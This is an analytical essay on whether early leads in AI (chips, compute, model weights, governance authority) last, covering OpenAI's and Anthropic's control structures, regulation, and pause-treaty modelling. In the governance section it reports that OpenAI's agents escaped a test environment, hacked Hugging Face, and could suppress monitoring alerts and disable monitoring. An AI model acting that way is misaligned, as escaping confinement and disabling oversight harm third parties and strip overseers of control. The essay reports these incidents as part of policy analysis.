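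The capacity to make chips changes most slowly, and a lead in it could last well over a decade, while a lead in chips themselves fades within a few years. Barnett (2026) notes in *The Closing Window* that a small number of factories produce virtually all high-end AI chips. These factories depend on a few suppliers for advanced memory and for the lithography machines that print the circuits, and new manufacturing processes have historically taken decades to mature. Barnett, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wants governments to keep the supply chain concentrated so that they could still restrain AI development later. The same concentration gives an advantage to whoever has a say over the supply chain, and chip export controls rely on it.

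### When a lead in compute stops showing in performance

A leader that keeps increasing its compute faster than a follower does may still lose its lead in what its AI systems can do, depending on how performance responds to compute. In *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026) worked out when the performance gap closes.

They compare a developer whose spending on training grows every year with one whose budget never changes. The follower still improves, because everyone benefits from better chips and better algorithms. Effective compute is the computing power a developer uses, scaled up for these improvements. Let the follower's effective compute grow $a$-fold a year and the leader's $b$-fold, with $b > a > 1$, from the same start $C_0$. Let $P(C)$ be performance at effective compute $C$, where $P$ is smooth and never falls as compute rises. The measure $P$ converges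 if, for all such $a$, $b$ and $C_0$,

$$\lim_{t\to\infty}\left[P(b^tC_0) - P(a^tC_0)\right] = 0$$

If $P$ is bounded above, the two developers' performance always converges, because both keep moving up towards the same ceiling. For example, a test scored from 0 to 100 percent is bounded.

If $P$ has no upper limit, Fogelson and colleagues prove that it converges if and only if

$$\lim_{C\to\infty}\frac{P(C)}{\ln\ln C} = 0$$

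In other words, performance has to grow more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute, which is extremely slow. The double logarithm is the border because the first logarithm turns exponential growth into linear growth, so $\ln(b^t)$ and $\ln(a^t)$ become $t\ln b$ and $t\ln a$. Their ratio is constant, and the second logarithm turns it into a constant difference, $\ln(\ln b/\ln a)$.

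With $a = 4$, $b = 16$ and $C_0 = 1$, we can compare three measures. The bounded one, $1 - 1/\sqrt{C}$, approaches 1 as compute grows, and its distance from 1 halves whenever compute quadruples.

| Years | Follower's compute | Leader's compute | Gap in $1 - 1/\sqrt{C}$ | Gap in $\ln\ln C$ | Gap in $\ln C$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 16 | 0.25 | 0.69 | 1.4 |
| 2 | 16 | 256 | 0.19 | 0.69 | 2.8 |
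| 5 | 1,024 | About 1 million | 0.03 | 0.69 | 6.9 |
| 10 | About 1 million | About 1 trillion | 0.001 | 0.69 | 13.9 |

The bounded score converges. The gap in $\ln\ln C$ stays at $\ln 2$, about 0.69, because $\ln 16$ is twice $\ln 4$. If $C_0$ is larger than 1, this gap starts smaller and approaches $\ln 2$. The gap in $\ln C$ grows by 1.4 every year.

These growth rates are close to real estimates. Fogelson and colleagues use annual gains of 1.36 times from more efficient chips and 2.8 times from better algorithms and data, so a developer with a fixed budget gains about 3.8-fold a year. A developer that also triples its spending each year gains about 11.4-fold. At those rates, the constant gap in $\ln\ln C$ would be 0.60.

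The result for unbounded measures also requires that the amount $P$ gains per unit of $\ln\ln C$ eventually either never rises or never falls. Without this condition, the result can fail. Suppose performance rises by one point, in a smoothed step, each time $\ln\ln C$ reaches 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on. Performance then grows more slowly on average than $\ln\ln C$, but the leader completes each step before the follower and stays a full point ahead until the follower catches up. The gap keeps returning, so it never settles at zero. The test is therefore unreliable for an open-ended ability that improves in rare jumps.

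Convergence can also take a long time. In the table, quadrupling compute halves the distance to the ceiling. For language models, Fogelson and colleagues estimate that halving the error rate takes roughly 90 times as much training compute. At that rate, the bounded gap in the example peaks after 3.2 years instead of 1, and takes 16 years instead of 5 to fall to 0.03. The theorem holds in both cases, but a 16-year gap could outlast the whole AI transition.

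Two assumptions behind the follower's progress could also fail. Leading developers may keep their best algorithms and data secret, which would slow the follower, though it would still converge with the leader on bounded measures as long as some progress reached it. The leader's spending may also stop growing faster than everyone else's. If two rivals' effective compute grows at the same rate and one always has ten times as much as the other, the gap between them stays at 2.3 in $\ln C$ and shrinks toward zero in $\ln\ln C$.

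### Which measure matters for power

The same ability can often be measured on either a bounded or an unbounded scale, so a chart that shows rivals converging may reflect the choice of measure. In an example from Fogelson and colleagues, one model gets each step of a task right 99 percent of the time and another 99.9 percent, and every step has to succeed. The models complete 90 and 99 percent of ten-step tasks, which looks like a small difference, but 0.004 and 37 percent of thousand-step tasks. The longest task that each completes half the time is 69 steps for the first and 693 for the second. People who want help with short tasks and check the results will soon hardly notice which model they use, but those who want to hand over a year's work will keep noticing the difference.

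Some kinds of power only require a model to pass a capability threshold. Fogelson and colleagues mention reliably guiding a novice through a key step towards a biological weapon, or automating a phishing campaign. Once a model can do this, being better at it adds little. Developers with small budgets eventually gain the same ability, so the early leader's compute delays the loss of its exclusive hold but doesn't prevent it.

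Contests between rivals are different because the outcome depends on relative strength. Fogelson and colleagues point out that a budget smartphone can now beat a world chess champion, so extra compute no longer matters against human players. In their framework, an engine's strength against other engines can still grow without limit. Suppose strength equals $\sqrt{C}$, and each side's chance of winning equals its share of the two sides' combined strength. If both start with equal compute, and the follower's grows 4-fold a year while the leader's grows 16-fold, the leader wins 67 percent of the time after one year, 80 percent after two and 97 percent after five. Both also become almost certain to beat any opponent whose strength stays the same.

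If military or commercial rivalry works like this, compute could give a lasting advantage over other AI developers even after it stops giving a special advantage over everyone else. Fogelson and colleagues add the extreme case of a prize that always goes to the best performer, such as a government contract. The leader can win every time, even as its lead shrinks towards zero. But they caution that attackers and defenders may need different abilities, so a model's score alone does not determine who would win a conflict.

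Two holders of equally good models are still unequal if one can run far more copies. If the compute available for running models also grew 16 times a year for the leader and 4 times a year for its rival, the leader could run 64 times as many copies after three years. Fogelson and colleagues leave open what the additional work would be worth. The value of additional copies may fall quickly in scientific research, where some experiments have to wait for earlier results, but much more slowly in surveillance or customer service, where each copy can deal with a different person.

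The second premise, that early holdings decide whose choices count, therefore depends on the kind of power. A compute lead that its holder keeps renewing could continue to matter in contests and in how much work gets done. Where reaching a threshold is enough, the lead gives only a temporary head start.

### Copying, theft and release

According to Barnett, the weights of the top open models total about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive and takes a little over two hours to send over a one-gigabit connection. Training a leading model may take 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs, the chips that do most AI computing, but a cluster of only a few GPUs can run it.

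A lead in weights is hard to protect. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) rated AI companies at level two or three on a five-level security scale, where level five means a company can withstand a top-priority operation by a well-resourced state. They doubted that quick fixes could raise companies to level four or five within months. Rivals can also train their own models on the answers of a leader's model, a method called distillation, without stealing the weights. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum concluded that it may be impossible for any developer to get far enough ahead to gain a decisive strategic advantage, which would let it dominate all rivals.

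Someone who steals a model's weights gets the model as it was on the day of the theft, while the developer goes on to train the next one. The thief also needs people able to use and improve the model, and enough compute to run it at scale. If a group with 100 chips steals a model from a developer with a million, the developer can still run ten thousand times as many copies. Theft therefore narrows the gap in model quality much more than the gap in how many copies each side can run, and it most helps rivals that already have plenty of compute.

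The relative value of weights falls as better models appear, but what a model can do stays the same. A model that could help someone cause a catastrophe in 2026 could still do so in 2036 if society's defences had not improved. Barnett rates the release of such a model as almost impossible to reverse, because authorities cannot recover every downloaded copy. Deletion is also hard to prove. Developers train on many chips at once and save many intermediate versions, so a company that had deleted a model might still be unable to convince a rival state that it had done so.

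A developer that withholds dangerous weights can therefore release them at any time, but it cannot undo a release. Withholding them does not permanently keep the capability from others, though, because others can train a similar model, and doing so gets cheaper each year. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls between 3-fold and 60-fold a year. Suppose a model needs 100,000 GPUs today. At the slow rate, a developer could train an equally capable model in the same time on about 400 GPUs after five years. At the fast rate, it would need only about 28 after two years. If the trend continued that long, a group that could not afford to train the first model could train its own equivalent without obtaining the original weights.

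A decision to publish dangerous model weights is an unusually clear case of an early choice that binds later ones. One person with access can publish them in a few hours without anyone else's consent, and the result is permanent. But publishing spreads an ability to many people, so its effect can easily outlast the advantage of whoever made the choice.

### Open models and restricted access

The lag between closed models and open ones, whose developers publish the weights, shows how long a developer's lead in weights lasts. Fogelson and colleagues cite an October 2025 Epoch AI estimate that the lag averaged around three months. Epoch AI's May 2026 estimate was about four months. The difference is small, and Fogelson and colleagues say the evidence is sparse and ambivalent on whether the gap is growing.

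A lag in months, unlike a gap in points, stays the same when the scale is stretched or squeezed. If an open model matches a score that a closed model reached four months earlier, the two scores also match on any other scale that ranks the models in the same order. How much of an advantage four months gives depends on how fast models improve. If the length of task that the best model can complete doubles every seven months, the leader can complete tasks about one and a half times as long as the follower can. If it doubles every four months, the leader can complete tasks twice as long.

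The lag is too short to confirm the theory that developers with fixed budgets catch up. In the model of Fogelson and colleagues, a follower with a fixed budget needs almost twice as long as the leader to reach any given level. Its score on a bounded test catches up with the leader's, but its lag in time keeps growing. Their illustration starts in March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4. A developer whose budget had stayed fixed since then would have been about 17 months behind by May 2026. Open developers were about four months behind, so something else must have helped them, probably larger budgets, distillation or both. If that help stopped, the lag could grow quickly, even if everyone's chips and algorithms kept improving as before.

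If open models keep following this closely, a closed developer will be alone at any given level of ability for only a few months, and can stay ahead only by continuing to improve its models. Such a lead is more like the American nuclear monopoly than a permanent seat on the Security Council, because followers need nobody's consent to catch up. Compute also matters more in this case, because a follower that has matched the leader's model still needs chips to run it.

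In 2026, developers have kept some of their most capable models from general release or offered them only to selected customers. These customers can query the models but have no copy of the weights, so the developer can end their access at any time. By choosing its customers, the developer decides who can use some of the most advanced AI.

Restricting access to a model can also make the true lag longer than the measured one. Suppose a developer limits a model to itself and chosen customers for six months before releasing it to the public, and open models match it four months after that. Anyone who relies on open models is then ten months behind, although a comparison with publicly available models would show a lag of four. Restricting access may also slow rivals, because distillation is harder when they cannot query the model.

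A developer that limits its model to a list of approved customers controls access only until a rival builds a comparable model and offers it more widely. If several leading developers restricted access in similar ways, excluded customers would have no comparable alternative until an open model caught up. A government could also order a developer to lengthen or shorten its list, if it had the authority and the developer complied.

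## Institutional authority: who may decide, and whether the rule holds

A government that orders a developer to restrict its models needs both institutional authority, the recognised right to decide, and the means to enforce the order, such as staff, information, money and allies. During Prohibition, the United States government had a clear legal right to ban alcohol and spent heavily on enforcement, but Americans kept making and drinking it. By contrast, a cloud company can immediately switch off the chips it rents to a developer, though no legislature gave it authority over AI policy.

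How far an early allocation of authority can bind later choices depends partly on whether the rule behind it is enforced. The right to veto amendments has helped preserve the five permanent seats on the UN Security Council, but a right can also remain in law for decades without changing anyone's behaviour if nobody enforces it.

### When a rule binds

In *Variation in Institutional Strength* (2009), the political scientists Steven Levitsky and María Victoria Murillo sort formal institutions by enforcement and stability. Strong institutions have both. If governments keep rewriting the rules, nobody can plan around them for long, even if people follow them. Levitsky and Murillo call stable rules that people ignore "window dressing".

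Stability matters because people adapt to a rule only if they expect it to last. Brinks, Levitsky and Murillo (2019), in *Understanding Institutional Weakness*, give the example of Argentina's Supreme Court. Its justices had secure tenure on paper, but governments routinely violated it during much of the twentieth century, and justices knew that a vote against the president could cost them their seats. They tended to side with the president early in a term and, as it ended, with whoever they expected to take over. People who expect an institution to disappear have little reason to make the investments that Pierson treats as a source of path dependence, so a weak institution may never become entrenched.

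Brinks and colleagues measure an institution's strength by the difference between what happens with the rule and what would happen without it. Suppose a law requires AI developers to use 20 percent of their compute for safety testing. Without the law they would use 5 percent, and with it they use 12. The law's strength is 7 percentage points, although developers fall well short of the target. A law that required only 5 percent would have a strength of zero despite perfect compliance, because developers would have used that much anyway.

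Procedural details can produce the same result. Peru's 1993 constitution created a Constitutional Tribunal that was a weaker check on President Fujimori than it looked. The legislature chose the seven justices and required six votes to strike down a law, so any two justices could keep a law in force. The government would have behaved in much the same way without the tribunal.

### Authority written into companies

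OpenAI began as a nonprofit and later raised money through a for-profit subsidiary. In October 2025 it turned the subsidiary into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose against profit. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept control under its *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with the California Department of Justice. The attorney general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, announced a day later that she did not object.

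Sources disagree about how much control the Foundation kept. JD Supra's *CA and DE AGs Secure Safety and Oversight Commitments* reports that Delaware's terms give the Foundation exclusive authority to appoint and remove the company's directors. The *november update* from Not For Private Gain, a group of critics, calls the right to fire directors non-exclusive. If that is right, someone else could remove a director, though the Foundation would still choose the replacement. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can also require safety measures, up to halting the release of a model. The Foundation could give up some of its rights, but it has to tell both attorneys general 21 days in advance, which gives them time to go to court.

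Most of the Foundation directors who hold these powers also sit on the board of the company they are supposed to check. Delaware required that within a year at least two Foundation directors, including the head of the safety committee, not sit on the company's board, according to WGMD's *DE Attorney General Kathy Jennings Completes Review of OpenAI Recapitalization*. The Foundation met this condition in September 2026, about six weeks before the deadline, by appointing the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. The advocacy site *OpenAI Report Card* (2026) counts two such directors out of eleven. A majority is six votes, so those two could overrule the company only with the support of four directors who also sit on its board. If the safety committee does not halt a release, outsiders also cannot easily tell whether it had no reason to or was unwilling to.

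State officials have been more visibly active. In July 2026 OpenAI's AI agents escaped a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. Baker (2026) reports in *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack* that Delaware's Department of Justice, which had approved the restructuring a year earlier, then subpoenaed OpenAI. California also subpoenaed the company and sued it on 16 November. The state wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). No court has tested the allegations, and OpenAI says the suit singles it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified.

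The Foundation is also a defendant, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026), so the state is now suing the body that was meant to keep the company to its mission. The reported claims are public nuisance and unfair competition, which California could probably have brought without the 2025 memorandum. By the measure of Brinks and colleagues, then, the memorandum contributed little to the suit. The case fits Levitsky and Murillo's argument, in *Lessons from Latin America*, that officials often find it easier to start enforcing an existing rule than to pass a new one.

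In October 2026, before selling shares to the public, Anthropic described a different structure in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). A Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees are meant to have no financial interest in the company, holds a special share that lets it elect and remove a majority of the board's directors. Another special share gives the seven co-founders 50.1 percent of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the other directors.

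The Trust's majority is less secure than it sounds. According to Head Topics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*, the Trust directly elects three of the seven directors, and the other shareholders, among whom the founders have a majority of votes, elect another three. The Trust nominates the seventh, but nobody can appoint or remove that director without the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders will probably control. If the Trust and the founders disagreed, neither would have a majority without the seventh director, whom the Trust could not replace on its own, so whoever held that seat when the dispute began might decide it.

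The founders' share also gives a few people a lot of power. Each continuing founder has one vote on how to use it, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. If a simple majority of them decides, four people can direct 50.1 percent of the general vote. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust, and that the Trust will run the company only once enough founders have left.

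The arrangement gives the Trust more authority later than it has now. It also slows any later attempt to take over the board. According to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*, once most founders have gone and their special share no longer exists, the directors will serve staggered three-year terms in three groups of similar size. Someone who won every election from then on would still need two rounds to get a majority. Brinks and colleagues argue that an institution's effect is clearest when it outlasts the people who made it. The Trust has not yet faced that test, because the founders who designed it are still in charge.

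Anthropic's scaling policy, its own rules for developing more capable models, was much easier to change. In February 2026 the company dropped an earlier pledge to pause, without needing approval from a regulator or court. Brinks and colleagues consider rules weak when they keep changing to suit the people they were meant to constrain. Ecuador's President Correa, for example, had the limit on his own re-election lifted, and his successor brought it back. Revisions that preserve a rule's effect, such as raising the minimum wage to match inflation, do not count as weakness in their account.

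Anthropic's change could count as adaptation if a pause by one company would achieve little while its rivals carried on. Mowshowitz reads the 2026 filing this way, as a statement that Anthropic will not slow development unilaterally. But a pledge to pause matters only when pausing would hurt the company that made it, and Anthropic had the power to rewrite its own pledge.

### Public authority over AI

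The European Union has put its rules into law. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act against developers of general-purpose models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model, and ask the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall it. It can also fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. Only an amendment agreed by the European Parliament and the member states' governments can remove these powers, though the EU's Court of Justice can cancel an individual fine.

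A fine works only if it costs more than obeying. Brinks and colleagues describe how France's larger parties paid fines rather than follow a law of 2000 that required them to put forward equal numbers of men and women. If an AI developer with a turnover of 50 billion euros faces a maximum fine of 1.5 billion and loses 200 million for each week without its new model, the fine equals seven and a half weeks of delay. If the developer sees only a 50 percent chance of the maximum fine, ignoring any order that would delay the model by more than about four weeks is cheaper. This calculation leaves out repeated fines and the harm to the company's reputation, which may matter more.

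Most new AI-specific rules in the United States are state laws or voluntary promises. An Illinois law provides for audits of AI developers, but the legislature could repeal it, a court could strike it down, or Congress could override it. The California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) mentions three federal attempts to stop states from regulating AI, all of which California opposed.

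President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. The companies promised internal controls on their models, an internal team to check the controls, outside auditors, and a board committee to review the audits and enforce repairs. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) notes that the accord has no formal enforcement mechanism. Any company could stop complying without anyone's permission, and a company that already had such controls could comply without changing anything.

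Federal policy has also changed direction quickly. In June the president ordered a voluntary scheme for the government to examine advanced models before release, but by late September he was praising corporate "self-policing", according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). Companies have little reason to organise around federal rules that may change in a few months.

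The accord could still gain legal weight. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) notes that voluntary commitments can shape what people consider reasonable conduct, even for companies that never signed. A judge in a negligence case might ask why a developer had skipped an audit that six others had promised. The White House was also considering whether to make the accord binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. A new federal Super Intelligence Force is discussing how existing liability laws apply to AI. If its 120 days run from the announcement, its report is due around the beginning of February 2027.

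The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, has more immediate power. It has opened an investigation into several AI companies, and Baker Botts expects it to compel executives to testify and hand over documents.

| Arrangement | Main power | Who could remove it | Record by mid-November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | Appoints the company's directors, can halt releases | The Foundation, after notice to two attorneys general | Second independent director appointed, California suing it |
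| Anthropic's Trust | Elects three of seven directors, nominates one more | Possibly founders and employees together | Founders still in charge |
| Anthropic's scaling policy | Limits the company's own development | Anthropic | Pledge to pause dropped |
| European Commission | Evaluates models, requests withdrawal, imposes fines | Parliament and member states | In force for about three months |
| White House accord | Companies check themselves | Each company, for itself | No enforcement mechanism |

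### Is authority the stickiest holding?

An advantage in compute fades within a few years unless its owner keeps buying chips, and open models have recently matched closed ones within months. Authority does not fade in the same way. The Trust's right to elect directors will apply to models that Anthropic has not yet designed, however many chips they take to train. The Commission's power over models on the European market will also extend to future models.

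Authority is also hard to remove when several parties have to agree. Suppose three bodies must all consent to a change in the same year, and each has an independent 30 percent chance of consenting in any given year. The yearly chance of change is then 0.3³, or 2.7 percent, and the average wait is about 37 years. If only one body had to consent, the wait would average a little over three years.

A crisis weakens this protection because it can lead all the bodies to consent at once. If a crisis occurs in one year out of twenty, and each body then has a 90 percent chance of consenting, the yearly chance of change rises to 6.2 percent and the average wait falls to 16 years. Multiple vetoes therefore protect a rule well in ordinary politics but less well during an upheaval such as the AI transition might bring.

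A rule can also last much longer on paper than in practice. In the version without crises, the rule has a 76 percent chance of surviving ten years. But one agency may be able to stop enforcing it without asking the other two bodies. If there is a 15 percent chance each year that the agency stops for good, the chance that the rule is still on the books and in force after ten years is 15 percent. Levitsky and Murillo add that limited enforcement often makes rules more stable. The people a rule would hurt have less reason to campaign against it if nobody applies it. Long survival is therefore poor evidence that an early grant of authority still has any effect, though an unused power can become important if officials start using it again.

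Enforcing authority over AI takes knowledge that the companies mostly hold. California says OpenAI answered its subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted messages. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively. Some of the state's evidence comes from OpenAI's own publications, including a report that its agents could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. This gives companies a reason to publish less about their failures, since officials can use what they publish against them. The Commission can fine a developer that refuses access for an evaluation, but it still has to know what to look for, and governments own little of the computing power needed to run large tests. According to IANS's *US AI primacy strategy faces oversight gap*, Washington will keep depending on the companies' assurances until it can assess advanced systems independently.

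Outside auditors could fill part of this gap, but somebody has to ensure that they are competent and independent of their clients. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, raises this problem with the White House accord. She has a commercial interest in the answer because her firm sells AI assurance services.

Governments may also depend on the AI industry's money. Investors put $366 billion of venture capital into the industry in California in 2026, about half of it linked to Anthropic and OpenAI, and this helped turn the state's budget deficit into a surplus, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). California sued OpenAI anyway, so this dependence does not rule out enforcement. It may matter more when a court order would cost the state a large part of its revenue from the industry.

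Authority over a company also matters only as much as the company does. If Anthropic fell well behind its rivals, the Trust would keep all its rights, but over a less important developer. A regulator with power over every developer in a large market has less of this problem, because its authority extends to whoever leads next. Of the arrangements in the table, the Commission's powers therefore have the best chance of making an early allocation of power last, if the Commission can show that it will use them against a developer that refuses to comply.

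## How long the decisive period could last

People who warn that the window for influencing the long-run outcome of AI is closing may mean any of three periods. The restraint period is the time during which governments could still slow or stop AI development. Catch-up time is how long a follower needs to reach the level of a leader that has stopped advancing. Response time is how long a country has to react after a rival secretly breaks an agreement. The lengths of these periods can differ by years, and a policy that lengthens one can shorten another.

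### Losing the ability to restrain development

Barnett asks whether governments could still impose restrictions if they concluded that AI had become too dangerous. He starts from a plan in which states would ban training runs above a set amount of compute, gather large groups of AI chips in monitored data centres, track new chips, restrict research that makes the compute limit ineffective, and check one another's compliance. He identifies fifteen ways governments could lose this option and rates how hard each would be to reverse.

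| | Almost impossible to reverse | Difficult to reverse | Reversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | | Existing chips become untraceable; new chip production becomes untraceable | Someone defeats the monitoring of chips |
| Limits on training | Algorithms keep improving; new methods need far less compute | Training spreads over many small sites; restrictions on research fail | |
| Dangerous models | Someone develops one; someone releases one; someone releases one that can run without human help | | |
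| Politics | | Society comes to depend on AI; relations among states change | AI companies gain influence; states refuse inspection; nobody enforces the rules |

The five entries in the first column are all methods or models, which people can copy and cannot unlearn. Most of the reversible entries are political, so a new government or a frightening accident could undo them.

A reversible failure can still have an irreversible result. Barnett marks eight of the other fourteen pathways as possible direct causes of someone developing a catastrophically dangerous model, and two of those eight, defeated monitoring and refused inspections, are reversible. A state could accept inspections after refusing them for five years, but it could not undo the training of a dangerous model during those years. His definition of "catastrophically dangerous" also includes models that could greatly speed up the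 development of more harmful ones, so developers might build such a model when it looks like a useful research assistant.

How long a limit on training compute would work depends mainly on how fast algorithms improve. Suppose training a dangerous model takes 1,000 times as much compute as the largest unmonitored cluster can supply. If the compute needed falls 3-fold a year, the slow end of the range Barnett cites, the limit works for 6.3 years. If it falls 60-fold a year, the fast end, the limit works for 1.7 years. Cutting the permitted size of unmonitored clusters to a tenth would add about two years in the slow case and seven months in the fast one.

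Barnett does not say when the option will be lost, and he doubts that anyone could recognise the date, because nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many or what a model will be able to do before its developer has trained it. He therefore advises governments to act early, but whether that follows also depends on the stakes. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance each year that the option disappears unnoticed, and that measures costing 1 unit a year would prevent this. Waiting a year saves 1 unit and loses, on average, a tenth of the option's value, so waiting makes sense only if the option is worth less than 10 units. Someone who agrees that the date is unknowable can still prefer to wait if they think the yearly chance is small or the measures are expensive.

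Barnett calls the costs relatively small, but some of his measures would also preserve the current distribution of power. He wants governments to limit direct sales of AI chips to small buyers and steer those buyers towards renting from the cloud, because a few large sites are easier to monitor. The hardware would then stay with the large cloud companies, and a rule meant to keep governments' options open would help those companies keep their position.

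How long the restraint period lasts also depends on how much restraint a government wants. Barnett's plan aims for very high assurance that nobody anywhere is training a dangerous model. He accepts that governments content with liability rules or safety reports need much less, and they could probably keep the ability to enforce those measures for longer. In mid-2026 the American government could still hold back models made by its own companies. Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks to comply with export controls, and OpenAI had to delay the full rollout of GPT-5.6 after officials found similar capabilities in it, according to Fortune (2026). These cases are weaker evidence that any government could stop training or bind developers abroad.

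### How long a leader stays ahead

A country that restrains its own developers has to consider how soon a rival would overtake them. The economist Li Gan, of Texas A&M University, has worked this out for a leader and a follower. In the model of Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, the follower advances through its own research and through diffusion, the spread of knowledge from the leader. Suppose that its own research moves at a constant speed $a$ and that diffusion closes a fraction $\delta$ of the remaining gap $G$ each month. If the leader stops, the gap shrinks according to

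$$\frac{dG}{dt} = -a - \delta G$$

Starting from a gap of $G_0$, the follower catches up after

$$T^* = \frac{\ln(1+u)}{\delta}, \qquad u = \frac{\delta G_0}{a}$$

where $u$ is the follower's initial progress from diffusion divided by its progress from its own research. The raw lead is the number of months by which the follower trails while both are moving. While both move equally fast, the follower's speed is the sum of its two sources of progress, $a + \delta G_0$, and dividing the gap $G_0$ by that speed gives the raw lead in months. The ratio of catch-up time to raw lead is then

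$$\frac{T^*}{\text{raw lead}} = \frac{(1+u)\ln(1+u)}{u}$$

Catch-up time is longer than the raw lead because a leader that stops also stops producing new ideas for others to copy. The follower soon runs out of these and has to close the rest of the gap with its own research. The table applies the formula to a raw lead of six months.

| $u$ | Share of the follower's initial progress from diffusion | Factor | Catch-up time |
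|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 1.0 | 6.0 months |
| 1 | 50% | 1.4 | 8.3 months |
| 4.4 | 81% | 2.1 | 12.4 months |
| 15.8 | 94% | 3.0 | 18.0 months |

Gan uses the third row, but $u = 4.4$ was not measured. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, had judged that a leading country might be four to eight months ahead and that a rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped. Gan looked for the mix of research and diffusion that makes a six-month lead consistent with a twelve-month catch-up time, using a fuller model in which progress accelerates. The model therefore assumes the twelve months, and the 81 percent follows from that assumption.

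Evidence on raw leads is easier to find. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) relays a November 2026 statement by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. A lead of six to twelve months would mean a catch-up time of about 12 to 25 months with $u = 4.4$, or about 8 to 17 months with $u = 1$. Open models have recently lagged closed ones by about four months, but this is also a raw lead, so it does not show how long open developers would need to catch a leader that had stopped.

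A leader that slows down without stopping can stay ahead much longer. In Gan's model, the follower never overtakes a leader that moves at least as fast as the follower's own research. In the main scenario, the follower's own research runs at 13 percent of the leader's full speed at the same capability and date. The leader could cut capability research from 50 percent of its compute to 0.85 percent and still finish first, after about 47 months instead of 18. But the follower would catch up just as the leader finished, so towards the end the leader would have almost no time to deal with a setback.

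Governments can also slow the follower. In Gan's simulation, halving the rate of diffusion, for example through better protection of algorithms, raises the catch-up time from 12 to 14.9 months. Cutting the follower's own research speed by a quarter, as chip controls might, raises it to 13.5 months. The two cuts differ in size and Gan does not estimate what either would cost, so the results do not show which policy is better.

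### How long rivals have to answer a breach

If both countries agree to pause, the gap between them stays the same, but in Gan's scenario companies go on installing chips and total compute doubles every six months. A follower that secretly resumed work after a year would have four times as much compute as at the start, and would catch the paused leader sooner. The response time shrinks month by month, although neither side has done anything wrong:

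| Months into the pause | 0 | 6 | 12 | 18 | 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Months the follower needs to catch up | 12.0 | 10.3 | 8.6 | 7.1 | 5.7 |

Gan then uses a small game to find when the two countries would no longer want the agreement. Each country values a mutual pause at 2.5, an open race at 1.0, a secret advance that the rival fails to answer at 3.2, and falling victim to such an advance at 0.6. If the victim finds out in time, it restarts its own programme and both end up in the race. Cheating therefore yields 1.0 if it is detected in time and 3.2 if it is not, compared with a certain 2.5 for keeping the agreement. Cheating is no better than keeping the agreement if the chance of timely detection is at least 0.7/2.2, or about 32 percent.

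Suppose that inspectors make $m$ findings a month on average, so that the chance of detecting a breach within $w$ months is $1 - e^{-mw}$. This reaches 32 percent when $mw = 0.383$, so a shorter response time requires more inspection. Inspection at intensity $m$ costs each country $27m$. Neither will pay more than 1.5, its gain from a mutual pause over a race, so $m$ can be at most 1.5/27, or about 0.056. Both conditions can hold only if

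$$w \ge \frac{0.383}{0.0556} \approx 6.9 \text{ months}$$

By 18.9 months into the pause, the follower's catch-up time is so short that inspection strict enough to prevent cheating would be a greater burden than the agreement is worth to either side. Other assumptions produce very different dates.

| Assumption changed | Last month at which cooperation is supportable |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
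| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never supportable |
| The victim needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months instead of six | 10.9 |
| The follower verifiably matches the leader's safety research | 25.5 |
| The leader would win 60 percent of control in a race, not 50 | 2.9 |

The game ends at 31.8 months, although the planned pause lasts 36, because after 31.8 months a cheater would not have time to catch up before the leader restarted on schedule. The last row shows how unequal power can undermine an agreement. A follower that expects to do badly in an open race also gains little from an agreement that preserves its weak position, so it is more tempted to advance in secret. Soviet leaders had a similar reason to reject the American offer of 1946.

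Gan describes the inputs as illustrative and says that no evidence guides the values placed on survival and control, so the 18.9-month figure is not a forecast of how long a treaty would last. The direction of the result is more robust, since catch-up time falls in every version of the model as long as compute keeps growing. In the model, an agreement that also froze the stock of chips would keep catch-up time from falling, but that would be a much larger sacrifice than pausing research. Gan also leaves out the possibility that the pause itself would lead companies to buy fewer chips.

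At the lowest level of inspection that deters cheating in the model, a country that cheated anyway would still succeed 68 percent of the time. The model also leaves out false alarms, which in practice might lead a country to restart for nothing.

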